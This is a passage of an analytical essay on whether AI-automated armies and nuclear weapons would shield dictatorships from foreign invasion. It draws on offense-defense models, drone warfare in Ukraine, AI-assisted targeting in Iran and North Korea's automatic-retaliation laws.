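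A surveillance system records the rulers as well as the people they want to watch. This partly offsets the advantage an automated regime would gain from having fewer drivers and bodyguards who might talk. A ruler could keep cameras away from his own movements, but a gap in the coverage might itself attract attention. Others besides Israel can break into cameras, and Scientific American notes that Hamas, Russia and Iran have all done so in other conflicts.

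Still, Israel used the cameras to find people. Nothing in these reports suggests that it took control of Iranian weapons or police, and the regime survived. Reading data from a poorly secured street camera is also much easier than giving orders to a military machine, whose designers would presumably take security more seriously. The closest thing to sabotage in the attacks of 2026 was in Venezuela, where cyber operations helped cause a blackout during the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, according to Lawfare. The blackout was temporary and did not bring Venezuela's forces under American command.

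The Iranian case is therefore good evidence that a regime can fail to secure a system it depends on, even after repeated warnings, but much weaker evidence that an invader could switch off an automated army. An automated regime would lose far more from such a failure than Iran did, so it would have more reason to prevent one.

### Two regimes facing the same invader

McMahon and Slantchev's formula allows a rough comparison between a dictatorship with a human army and one with an automated army. Suppose that both face an invader of strength 4. The automated army also has a strength of 4, because its ruler is not afraid to build one that large. If its software works, it has a 50% chance of holding out. If the invader has a probability *f* of disabling all the machines through a shared flaw, the chance of holding out is

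(1 − *f*) × 50%

The human army's chance depends on how much its ruler has weakened it and on whether the soldiers stay. The last column in the table gives the value of *f* above which the automated regime would be easier to conquer. The figure for desertion, half the army's strength, is invented.

| The human army | Its chance of holding out | Shared-flaw risk that cancels the benefit of automation |
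|---|---|---|
| Full strength, because its ruler knew the threat was large | 50% | Any risk at all |
| Coup-proofed, because its ruler expected a small threat | 35% | 29% |
| Coup-proofed, and desertion halves its strength | 22% | 57% |

These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that the answer depends on how well the human army fights and how secure the machines are. Replacing an army that already fights well adds a new danger without any defensive benefit. Replacing an army like Saddam's would weaken the regime's defence only if the machines were very insecure. Dictators who fear their armies have the strongest motive to replace them, so the regimes most likely to automate may also be those whose defence against invasion would improve most.

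The comparison also assumes that machines and soldiers fight equally well for the same money. If machines were half as effective, then even with perfect security the automated army would have a strength of 2 and a 33% chance of holding out, slightly worse than the coup-proofed human army. If they were twice as effective, the chance would be 67%, and the shared-flaw risk would have to exceed 47% to cancel the automated army's advantage over the coup-proofed one.

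*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that rulers who have weakened their armies look for substitutes, such as alliances or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A ruler with a loyal and effective army would need these substitutes less, though one who distrusted his own software might want them more.

The invader would not know the value of *f* either. An update may have removed a flaw that its hackers found last year, and a large-scale test would alert the regime. If the invader relied on the flaw and sent a small army, that army could face a force that still worked and would not flee. A cautious government would therefore send enough troops to win without the flaw, and if it could not, it would probably not invade.

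## How AI changes the contest between invader and defender

Drones and AI have so far helped more with destroying targets than with taking territory. In Ukraine, drones cause most of the casualties, yet the front has barely moved in four years. In Iran, American forces used AI to help choose thousands of targets, but the regime survived. An outside power with a large lead in AI could probably still conquer an automated regime, but an invader with no lead would be at a disadvantage. If the regime itself led in AI, foreign armies might no longer threaten it.

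### Taking a capital and destroying a target

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to take territory or destroy forces compared with defending them, at given levels of spending. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann express it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

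Defending is usually cheaper than attacking, partly because soldiers are easier to hit when they advance than when they stay behind cover. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), a paper on the economics of contests, mentions two other common explanations, the cost of long supply lines and the cost of keeping seized territory. But this advantage does not protect a regime from a much richer enemy. If an attacker must spend three times as much as the defender to win, a dictator is safe from a state that spends twice as much on the war as he does, but in trouble against one that spends ten times as much.

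Scholars disagree about how useful the concept of an offense-defense balance is. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether technology, geography and human factors combine into a meaningful balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, avoid part of the problem by treating each kind of attack separately, so the balance for sinking a ship can differ from the balance for capturing a city, even when the same two countries are fighting.

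A missile has to arrive only once, whereas an army that wants to take a capital has to reach it, bring up fuel and ammunition, and stay. Garfinkel and Dafoe show why this matters when both sides acquire more weapons. Suppose an attacker fires *A* missiles at a warship and the defender fires *D* interceptors, spread evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability *P* of stopping its missile, and each missile that gets past has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

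*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If *P* is 50%, *Q* is 100% and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, a quarter of the missiles get through. An attack with 12 missiles produces three hits, and one with 1,200 produces 300. The defender is much worse off against the larger attack, even though it has bought a hundred times as many interceptors. A solid wall of interceptors around the ship might work better, but they would get in each other's way.

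### Why more forces can help the attacker first and the defender later

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion gives a different result. The attacker can strike at any of several points along a border. The defender does not know which, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its army at a few points. Defenders have an advantage wherever the two sides meet, and only so many troops can usefully fight in one place before they get in each other's way.

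Their main example has ten points and requires the attacker to outnumber the defender by two to one at any point where it breaks through. If an army of size 1 is the largest that can fight at a single point, and both armies have size *x*, the force that breaks through is

*x* × (1 − 2 × *x*/10)

for whole numbers up to five. The table shows the results.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
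|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, extra troops help the attacker, because the defender's line is thin everywhere and the attacker can choose where to strike. As the armies grow, the defender fills the gaps. Once the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker cannot outnumber it by two to one anywhere.

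At that level, even an attacker with ten times as many troops would fail, because they could not all fight at the same place. This would greatly help a dictator facing a richer enemy, but the result depends on the model having only one round. In a real war, the attacker could send a second wave against defenders who had already taken losses. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that the general pattern would hold over several rounds, though they have not examined this in depth. They may well be right, but it is hard to believe that a large enough army would never get through.

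Garfinkel and Dafoe use France in 1940 as an example of a defender with a gap. The French had built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications, along part of their eastern border but not along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. The German plan took advantage of this. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have closed the gap if France and Germany had both spent twice as much. In Normandy in 1944, the Allies used deception to make the Germans defend many possible landing places. With much larger armies on both sides, the Germans could have defended all of them.

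AI could greatly increase the number of weapons each side can use. Training a soldier takes many months, but a state can copy software at almost no cost and may be able to build small robots very cheaply. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger drone swarms to help attackers at first. Defenders might benefit later if they could fill the air around a target with their own drones, which can hover and coordinate in a way that interceptor missiles cannot. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

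The same reasoning applies to software flaws, including those shared by every machine in an automated army. If a system has ten flaws, and attacker and defender search independently and find two each, the attacker will on average know of 1.6 that the defender has missed. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, and falls to zero if each finds all ten. Better tools for finding flaws could therefore make automated armies less secure for some years and more secure afterwards, as long as programmers do not add new flaws faster than the tools find old ones.

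### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

The Russia-Ukraine war is the best test so far of what happens when both sides have very large numbers of cheap drones. The Ukrainian General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70%, to drones (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Ukrainian units earn points for verified kills and exchange the points for equipment, so they have a motive to overcount, although the Defence Ministry says it has video of every drone strike it counts.

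A Ukrainian military spokesman said the "kill zone", where drones make movement extremely dangerous, was up to 20 kilometres deep. Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults because much cheaper drones would spot and hit them. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) describes a zone 10 to 20 miles wide along a front of more than 700 miles.

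Both armies still have to supply the soldiers inside this zone, and Ukraine increasingly uses ground robots to do it. Ukrainian robot missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Few of these missions involve fighting. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in one assault brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations and 2% are combat. In one rescue, Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch a soldier who was trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him back alive.

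Robots have also begun to attack. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat carried an armed robot to a Russian-held spit on the Black Sea coast, where the robot landed and opened fire. *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Ukraine has started using large drones to drop robots behind Russian positions.

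In the largest of these attacks, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, but Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

### Whether drones favour the defender

Drones arguably favour defenders because an attacker has to move, and drones make movement deadly. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that they make it difficult for Russian troops to approach Ukrainian positions. A few drone operators can also watch a stretch of front that once needed hundreds of soldiers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, this lets a defender cover every point with far fewer resources.

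People who expect cheap, precise weapons to favour attackers again can point out that an attacker can now lose machines instead of soldiers. Axe thinks the defeat of the 28 robots will not matter much, because Ukraine is making tens of thousands of such machines and a later attack could succeed. Robots that land from the sea or air also force a defender to protect more places, which reopens gaps in the line. In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan used drones to destroy many Armenian tanks and air-defence systems in Nagorno-Karabakh, and within 44 days its infantry had retaken much of the territory it wanted.

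Azerbaijan's opponents had few comparable drones and weak defences against Azerbaijan's, whereas Russia and Ukraine both have enormous numbers of them. The results of the two wars therefore don't contradict each other, since drones seem to help whichever side has more of them, and to help the defender when both sides have plenty. An automated regime would presumably have plenty, so Ukraine is the better comparison.

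This comparison warrants caution for two reasons. First, mines, trenches and the inability of either air force to control the sky have also kept the front in place, and trench lines barely moved for much of the First World War without any drones. Second, people still operate most of the machines in Ukraine by remote control. Large numbers of robots that could navigate and coordinate an attack on their own might break through defences that stop today's robots, though the defender's drones would improve too.

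### AI targeting in Iran

The Iran war shows how quickly a state with a large technological lead can strike from the air. The United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with its help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

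Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The criticism is fair, but the war provides little evidence about whether AI would help an invasion, because the United States did not attempt one. Those strikes could not replace an army, though they might have cleared the way for one advancing on Tehran.

On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, but *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays what officials familiar with it told Bloomberg. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Satellite images showed separating walls and a playground,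 and some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had updated the database. The officials also blamed hurried decisions and heavy reliance on AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Both accounts could be partly right. Software can process a false record exactly as designed, and officers who had to approve targets quickly would have had little time to notice the mistake. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters most.

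Such errors would probably be more common in an invasion. An air force can choose its targets months ahead, but an army fighting through a city has to judge what is in each building as it arrives, often from records the fighting has already made out of date.

### When the outsiders lead

An outside state with better AI than the regime could find gaps in the defences sooner and destroy many of the regime's machines from a distance before its own forces crossed the border. It might also find flaws that the regime had missed. If it found all ten of the flaws in the earlier example and the regime found only five, it would know five ways to attack that the regime could not yet block.

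The invader could also lose far fewer people. American leaders in 1945 hesitated to invade Japan because of the expected casualties, and Tanzania might have stopped short of Kampala if every town had resisted. If an invader sent machines first, resistance would mostly cost it money. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) opens by quoting an article on Ukraine's robots, according to which the robots go to the enemy first to protect the infantry. This could matter more to a rich democracy than any improvement in weapons, since its voters would probably tolerate losing 50,000 robots much more easily than losing 5,000 soldiers.

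A small lead in AI might not be enough for an invader to win. The regime would be fighting on its own territory with short supply lines, and cheap drones could make up for much of its disadvantage in software. The invader's lead might also become less useful over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that when a technology nears its performance limit, the leader may have little advantage left, so the outcome depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. For instance, if target-spotting software is already right 99.9% of the time, a better version adds very little.

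### When the two sides are level

If neither side had better AI, the invader would have to rely on surprise or numbers. Its best chance might come early, while both sides had few machines and the defender could not cover its whole border. Once both had millions of machines, the defender could cover every approach, and an invader with a similar budget would probably fail.

The regime would still be vulnerable to a much larger state or an alliance. Iraq in 2003 could not have matched American spending whatever software it used. The relative size of the two economies would matter about as much as it always has, except that a regime that replaced its soldiers with machines would get full value from its military budget because it would lose no forces to desertion.

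Two states with equally matched armies could still destroy each other's cities and factories, because missiles favour the attacker even when ground combat does not. Two automated states might therefore be able to do enormous damage to each other but not to conquer each other. Nuclear weapons have already put some pairs of countries in a similar position.

### When the regime leads

A dictatorship with a large lead in AI could be impossible to invade for economic reasons as well as military ones. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and AI lets one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%. After ten years, the first economy is about ten times as large as the second:

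(1.30 ÷ 1.03)^10 ≈ 10.3

A regime would need much less than this to be safe. At a balance of 3:1, it could hold off an enemy that spent three times as much. If the regime began with an economy a tenth the size of its enemy's and both spent the same share of income on defence, its defence spending would reach a third of the enemy's after a little over five years of growth at these rates.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme possibility. At present, a country that produces more does not necessarily grow faster, so the ratio between two economies growing at the same rate stays constant. If AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could turn its output directly into more workers, which would produce more output and then more workers. Its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. The article illustrates this with the equation

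*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is the number of years and *k* sets the speed. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let *k* be 0.01, so that they begin by growing at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years, the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller. After 49 years, it is about fifty times the size. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so it must stop applying before then, but it shows how a modest early lead could become overwhelming. Most economists, as the article acknowledges, do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

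Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with each other grow partly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the rest of the world had the same technology and traded freely, it would outgrow the United States. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States could conceivably reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. But no country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade could temporarily reduce a country's output to a third of its previous level.

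Most present dictatorships are far too small to reach half of world output by this route. China is the obvious exception, and Forethought also considers a small group seizing power in the United States. A smaller regime would need a long head start. In a comment under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argues that even a small nation could succeed if it were years ahead and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. If this is right, outsiders would have to act while the regime was still weak enough to defeat, which might be before most of them saw it as a threat.

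### How long a lead would last

Forethought treats copying as the strongest objection to its argument. The leading country has to make discoveries, but other countries can buy its products, take them apart, hire its engineers or steal its designs. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training methods.

Rivals can also learn from a model just by using it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that an unnamed US official said Washington mainly attributes the shrinking gap to distillation. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.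 The official had a reason to play down China's own research, and the other two may have had a reason to defend it, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Copying could make the lead in the growth example much smaller. If the slower country learned to grow at 30% after two years, the leader's economy would stay about 1.6 times as large. If it took five years, the ratio would be about 3.2. The lead would reach tenfold only if the slower country took ten years.

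A dictatorship might be unusually good at preventing others from copying its technology. Companies in a market economy compete to sell their technology abroad, and a government that stops them gives up income. Forethought suggests that a small group in control of a country, with obedient AI running the government and much of the economy, could block such sales. According to the LessWrong comment, leaks and spying would also decline sharply once AI systems did the research, because no humans would know the secrets. But a regime that sold nothing abroad would earn less and learn less from others, and keeping its software secret would not protect it from hackers.

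A lead in AI also takes time to become a lead on the battlefield, because armies rely on equipment bought over many years. Suppose the two countries in the growth example spend the same share of their income on weapons and keep everything they buy. After ten years, the faster-growing country's economy is ten times as large as the other's, but it has spent only about four times as much on weapons in total, because most of its extra income came late. If weapons arrive three years after the money is spent, its arsenal is only about 2.6 times as large. Its newer weapons would presumably be better, so this ratio somewhat understates its strength.

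Ukraine's experience suggests that the delay can be short for simple machines. Over one year, one brigade's robots went from delivering 30 tonnes of supplies a month to delivering 300. But the country was fighting for survival and mostly buying small vehicles. Warships, power stations and chip factories take much longer to build, and an army in peacetime has less reason to hurry.

These delays would hold back an invader more than a regime that only wanted to defend itself. The regime needs weapons that can cover its own territory, but an invader also needs ships, transport aircraft and enough supplies to keep fighting far from home.

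### Whether machines could hold a country

An army that reaches the capital still has to control the country, and far more of its soldiers can die doing that than died in the invasion, as happened to the United States in Iraq. If robots could patrol the streets and guard the power stations, far fewer of the occupier's soldiers could die.

Ukraine's robots have held some positions against attack, and Noone reports that their use for holding and retaking positions accelerated during 2026. But holding a trench mostly means shooting at anyone who approaches, and in an occupied city nearly everyone who approaches is a civilian. The Minab strike shows how badly a military can misjudge who is in a building even when it has had years to find out. An occupier that did not care about killing civilians would find it easier to control a city with robots.

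An occupier would also need many machines. Military planners often assume that an occupation takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 500,000 for a country of 25 million. Ukraine's ground robots completed about 800 missions a day in August 2026, mostly carrying supplies, and human teams had to load, steer and repair them. Machines that could watch a street day and night might reduce the number needed, but they would still need maintenance crews, whom saboteurs could attack.

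An automated regime might leave its conqueror with fewer armed opponents than Saddam Hussein's did, because it would have fewer human soldiers to go home with their rifles. Some of its machines might keep fighting from tunnels and forests after the ruler was dead, but an occupier that held the power stations and factories could eventually wear them down.

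## Nuclear weapons as protection against conquest, and whether AI could undo it

No foreign army has conquered a country that had nuclear weapons. A dictator who has them can deter even an enemy that would easily win the ground war, because the damage from one warhead on a city would outweigh almost anything the invader could gain. AI might help a powerful state find and destroy a small arsenal, but the attacker would have to be nearly certain of destroying all of it and could not test the attack beforehand. But most dictatorships have no nuclear weapons and no ally that would use them in their defense.

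### How a few warheads can deter an invasion

A government thinking of invading a nuclear-armed dictatorship has to allow for retaliation as well as the ordinary costs of war. If it is rational, it will invade only if

*G* > *C* + *p* × *D*

where *G* is the gain it expects from overthrowing the regime, *C* is the cost of the conventional war, *p* is the chance of nuclear retaliation and *D* is the damage that retaliation would do.

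Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would accept 20,000 deaths among its own people to remove a dictator, and expects to lose 5,000 in the ground war. If the dictator has no nuclear weapons, it invades. If he can destroy a city and kill 500,000 people, it should invade only if the chance of retaliation is below 3%:

(20,000 − 5,000) ÷ 500,000 = 0.03

The invader would probably try to destroy the arsenal first. Whether the dictator can still deter it then depends on his second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first attack. Suppose he has 50 warheads, and each independently has a 1% chance of surviving the attack and reaching a city. The chance that at least one arrives is about 39%:

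1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

If each warhead's chance is only 0.1%, the figure is about 5%, which is still too high for this invader. To get below 3%, it would have to cut each warhead's chance to about 0.06%. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, this is why optimists often argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters.

The calculation assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, but real weapons often fail together. If every launcher receives its orders over the same network, an attacker can stop them all by cutting that network. In the extreme case, each warhead still has a 1% chance of arriving, but either all 50 arrive or none does. The chance that any arrive then falls from 39% to 1%, while the damage if they do is up to fifty times as great. A government that looked only at the expected number of deaths would be no more willing to attack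 than before. One that cared mainly about its chance of escaping unharmed would be much more tempted, because that chance would rise from 61% to 99%.

The chance of retaliation also depends on whether anyone would give the order. Using nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed enemy risks destruction in return, so a threat to use them over a minor dispute is hard to believe. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about AI and deterrence for Foreign Affairs in 2025 and explained their argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They say contests between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run greater risks. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but have had little success forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes.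 A ruler about to lose his capital, and probably his life, has little reason to hold back, so his threat is most believable when an enemy is trying to conquer him.

### A short record with no conquests

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). A tenth, South Africa, built a few in the 1980s and later dismantled them. Together, the ten have had nuclear weapons for roughly 500 country-years, and nobody conquered any of these countries in that time.

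This record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Invaders ended post-war autocracies at a rate of about 0.22% a year, on the middle estimate from the data of Geddes and her co-authors. If nuclear weapons made no difference and that rate applied to all ten countries, one would expect about one conquest in 500 years, and there would be a one-in-three chance of seeing none:

e^(−0.0022 × 500) ≈ 0.33

Nuclear powers are also unusual countries. The United States, Russia, China and India are so large that few governments would try to conquer them even if they had no nuclear weapons. North Korea is the only small dictatorship with nuclear weapons, and it first tested one in 2006. The case for nuclear deterrence therefore depends more on the obvious horror of retaliation than on how long nuclear powers have gone unconquered.

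Nuclear weapons have not prevented smaller attacks. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Ukraine has hit targets linked to Russia's nuclear forces, that Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities, and that India and Pakistan attacked each other in May 2025. India even struck infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. But none of these attackers was trying to take its enemy's capital, and their limited aims gave the other side less reason to use its most destructive weapons.

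Nuclear weapons also don't protect a regime from its own people. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed in 1991, after soldiers and officials refused to support a coup by hardliners. Automation might protect a ruler against that kind of disobedience, and nuclear weapons might protect him against invasion. A dictator with both protections would no longer face most of the threats that have ended dictatorships.

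### Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran

People who think dictators need nuclear weapons usually compare three regimes that outsiders attacked with one they did not.

| Country | Nuclear position | What foreign powers did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | No active programme | Conquered it |
| Libya, 2011 | Gave up an early-stage programme in 2003 | Bombed government forces while rebels took the capital |
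| North Korea, since 2006 | Growing arsenal | Imposed sanctions but did not attack |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Enriched uranium but no known bomb | Bombed it in both years and killed its leader in the second |

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger secret programme. United Nations inspectors dismantled that programme after the Gulf War of 1991. The United States said in 2003 that Saddam was rebuilding it, but American investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no evidence of this. Saddam was vulnerable because his enemies feared a bomb that he did not have and so could not use to deter them.

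Muammar Gaddafi agreed to abandon Libya's nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's government said that year that Libya had been tricked into disarming, and many commentators have drawn the same lesson. The lesson is only partly convincing, because Libya had assembled little of the uranium enrichment equipment it bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and nobody knows whether it would have had a working weapon by 2011. If it had, NATO might have hesitated to bomb, but the uprising would still have happened.

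North Korea is the best example of a small dictatorship that built a bomb and survived. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026), the country had about 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026 and could make enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. But these weapons added to protection it already had. North Korea survived for more than fifty years after the Korean War before its first nuclear test. Its artillery could shell Seoul, and it had an alliance with China. The United States considered bombing its main nuclear site in 1994 but decided against it, largely because of the war that might follow.

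Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. Aris (2026), in *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike*, contrasts America's willingness to bomb Iran with its reluctance to fight Russia directly. The contrast is real, though Russia is also much larger and stronger than Iran.

The nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran were among the attackers' main reasons for going to war. An unfinished programme raises *G* in the deterrence inequality, because an enemy gains more by acting before the bomb is ready, but it leaves *p* at zero. So a regime that tries to build nuclear weapons is likely to become less safe before it becomes safer. North Korea's artillery helped it get through that period, but Iran's missiles and foreign militias did not do the same for Iran.

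### Retaliation after the ruler is dead

If only the ruler can order a nuclear strike, an enemy may be able to prevent retaliation by opening the war with an attack that kills him, like the one that killed Ali Khamenei. A ruler can guard against this by arranging for the weapons to be used even if he is dead.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to allow retaliation if a nuclear attack cut off its leaders. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that people still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In most accounts, it watched for signs of a nuclear attack and then tried to reach the Soviet General Staff. If nobody answered, it transferred launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order. Winter-Levy describes it as a way to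 trigger retaliation automatically, but in Horowitz's account it took over from missing leaders, and officers still had to act. Britain has a much simpler arrangement, in which its submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if he concludes an attack has destroyed the country.

North Korea seems to promise something similar in a law it passed in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* quotes the law as requiring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers Kim Jong Un's command of the nuclear forces. South Korea and the United States had practised strikes on the North Korean leadership, and with this law North Korea warned them that killing Kim would not save them from his weapons. The law also set up an organisation to help Kim make nuclear decisions, but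 it will probably have little real influence, according to APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*.

North Korea then amended its constitution in March 2026, about three weeks after Khamenei's death. South Korean intelligence officials described the changes in May. The automatic retaliation reported then closely resembles the 2022 law, although The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* presented it as a new rule. Article 89 contains a clearer change. It gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the authority to use them, according to Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*. The equivalent article in the 2023 constitution named him supreme commander of all the armed forces, according to a comparison in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments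 Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture*. North Korea put the new text online in November. Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026) lists Kim's greater power over nuclear forces among the four main changes but does not mention an automatic strike.

None of this shows that North Korea has a machine that can launch missiles on its own. "Automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders. If so, retaliation still depends on those officers' cooperation. An officer who received the order after Kim's death would know that obeying would probably kill him and his family. An invader might persuade him to do nothing by promising to spare him.

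An automated regime would not have this weakness, because its machines would carry out a dead ruler's threat regardless of what happened to them. In a survey experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz tested how members of the British parliament and the general public might respond to such a threat. In their scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. People found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when a machine would carry it out. Survey respondents may be braver or more timid than a government in a real crisis, but the result fits the idea that people doubt nuclear threats partly because a human being might not go through with them.

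The danger for the ruler is that the machine might launch by mistake. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that was not happening. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction, a human check that an automatic launcher would have lacked. The average risk of invasion in the post-war period was about 0.2% a year. A ruler who faced that risk would make himself less safe by installing the machine if its chance of starting a nuclear war by accident were higher than 0.2% a year. Horowitz adds that leaders generally dislike giving up control over how a war escalates. That gives them good reason to keep a human in the process, even if it makes their threats less credible.

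### Finding launchers and submarines

An attacker could try to disarm a nuclear state by destroying its weapons, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever it launched. Lalwani and Winter-Levy use the Cold War term "splendid first strike" for a strike that destroys every weapon.

Even before recent advances in AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that technology had dramatically improved states' ability to destroy each other's nuclear forces. Countries had mainly protected their weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. According to a King's College London summary of their argument, more accurate missiles have made hardening less useful, and better sensors have made hiding harder. Lieber and Press also point out that accurate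 missiles can carry much smaller warheads, which would produce less fallout and kill fewer civilians. A government that would never kill millions of people to disarm an enemy might consider it if the toll were in the tens of thousands.

Mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles, are the weapons most vulnerable to better sensors. Their crews hide them in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Satellites and aircraft already collect more images and signals than human analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. China has displayed many of its launchers in public parades, so an attacker has pictures to train its software on.

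Finding a truck once is not enough, because it may have moved by the time a missile arrives. A launcher that travels at speed *v* for time *t* could be anywhere within an area of

π × (*v* × *t*)²

A truck-mounted launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour, roughly the flight time of a missile between the United States and Russia. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that submarines close to the target could fire missiles on low paths that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. That would shrink the area to about 310 square kilometres and let the attacker use far fewer warheads. The real areas are smaller in both cases because trucks have to use roads.

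The defender can often respond cheaply. If a launcher drives twice as fast, the attacker has to cover four times the area. Netting over roads hides movements, and dummy trucks force the attacker to waste warheads or guess which targets are real. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites and move its launchers while the attacker could not see them. A country does not need to match its enemy's AI to do most of this. It could also use AI to design better deceptions, as the RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued.

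Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern missile submarines are so quiet that two have sometimes collided. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous for an attacker. The attacker might use AI to combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect wakes on the surface. Pimpale suggests that large constellations of radar satellites could detect moving submarines, while satellites with lasers could detect stationary ones down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine continuously.

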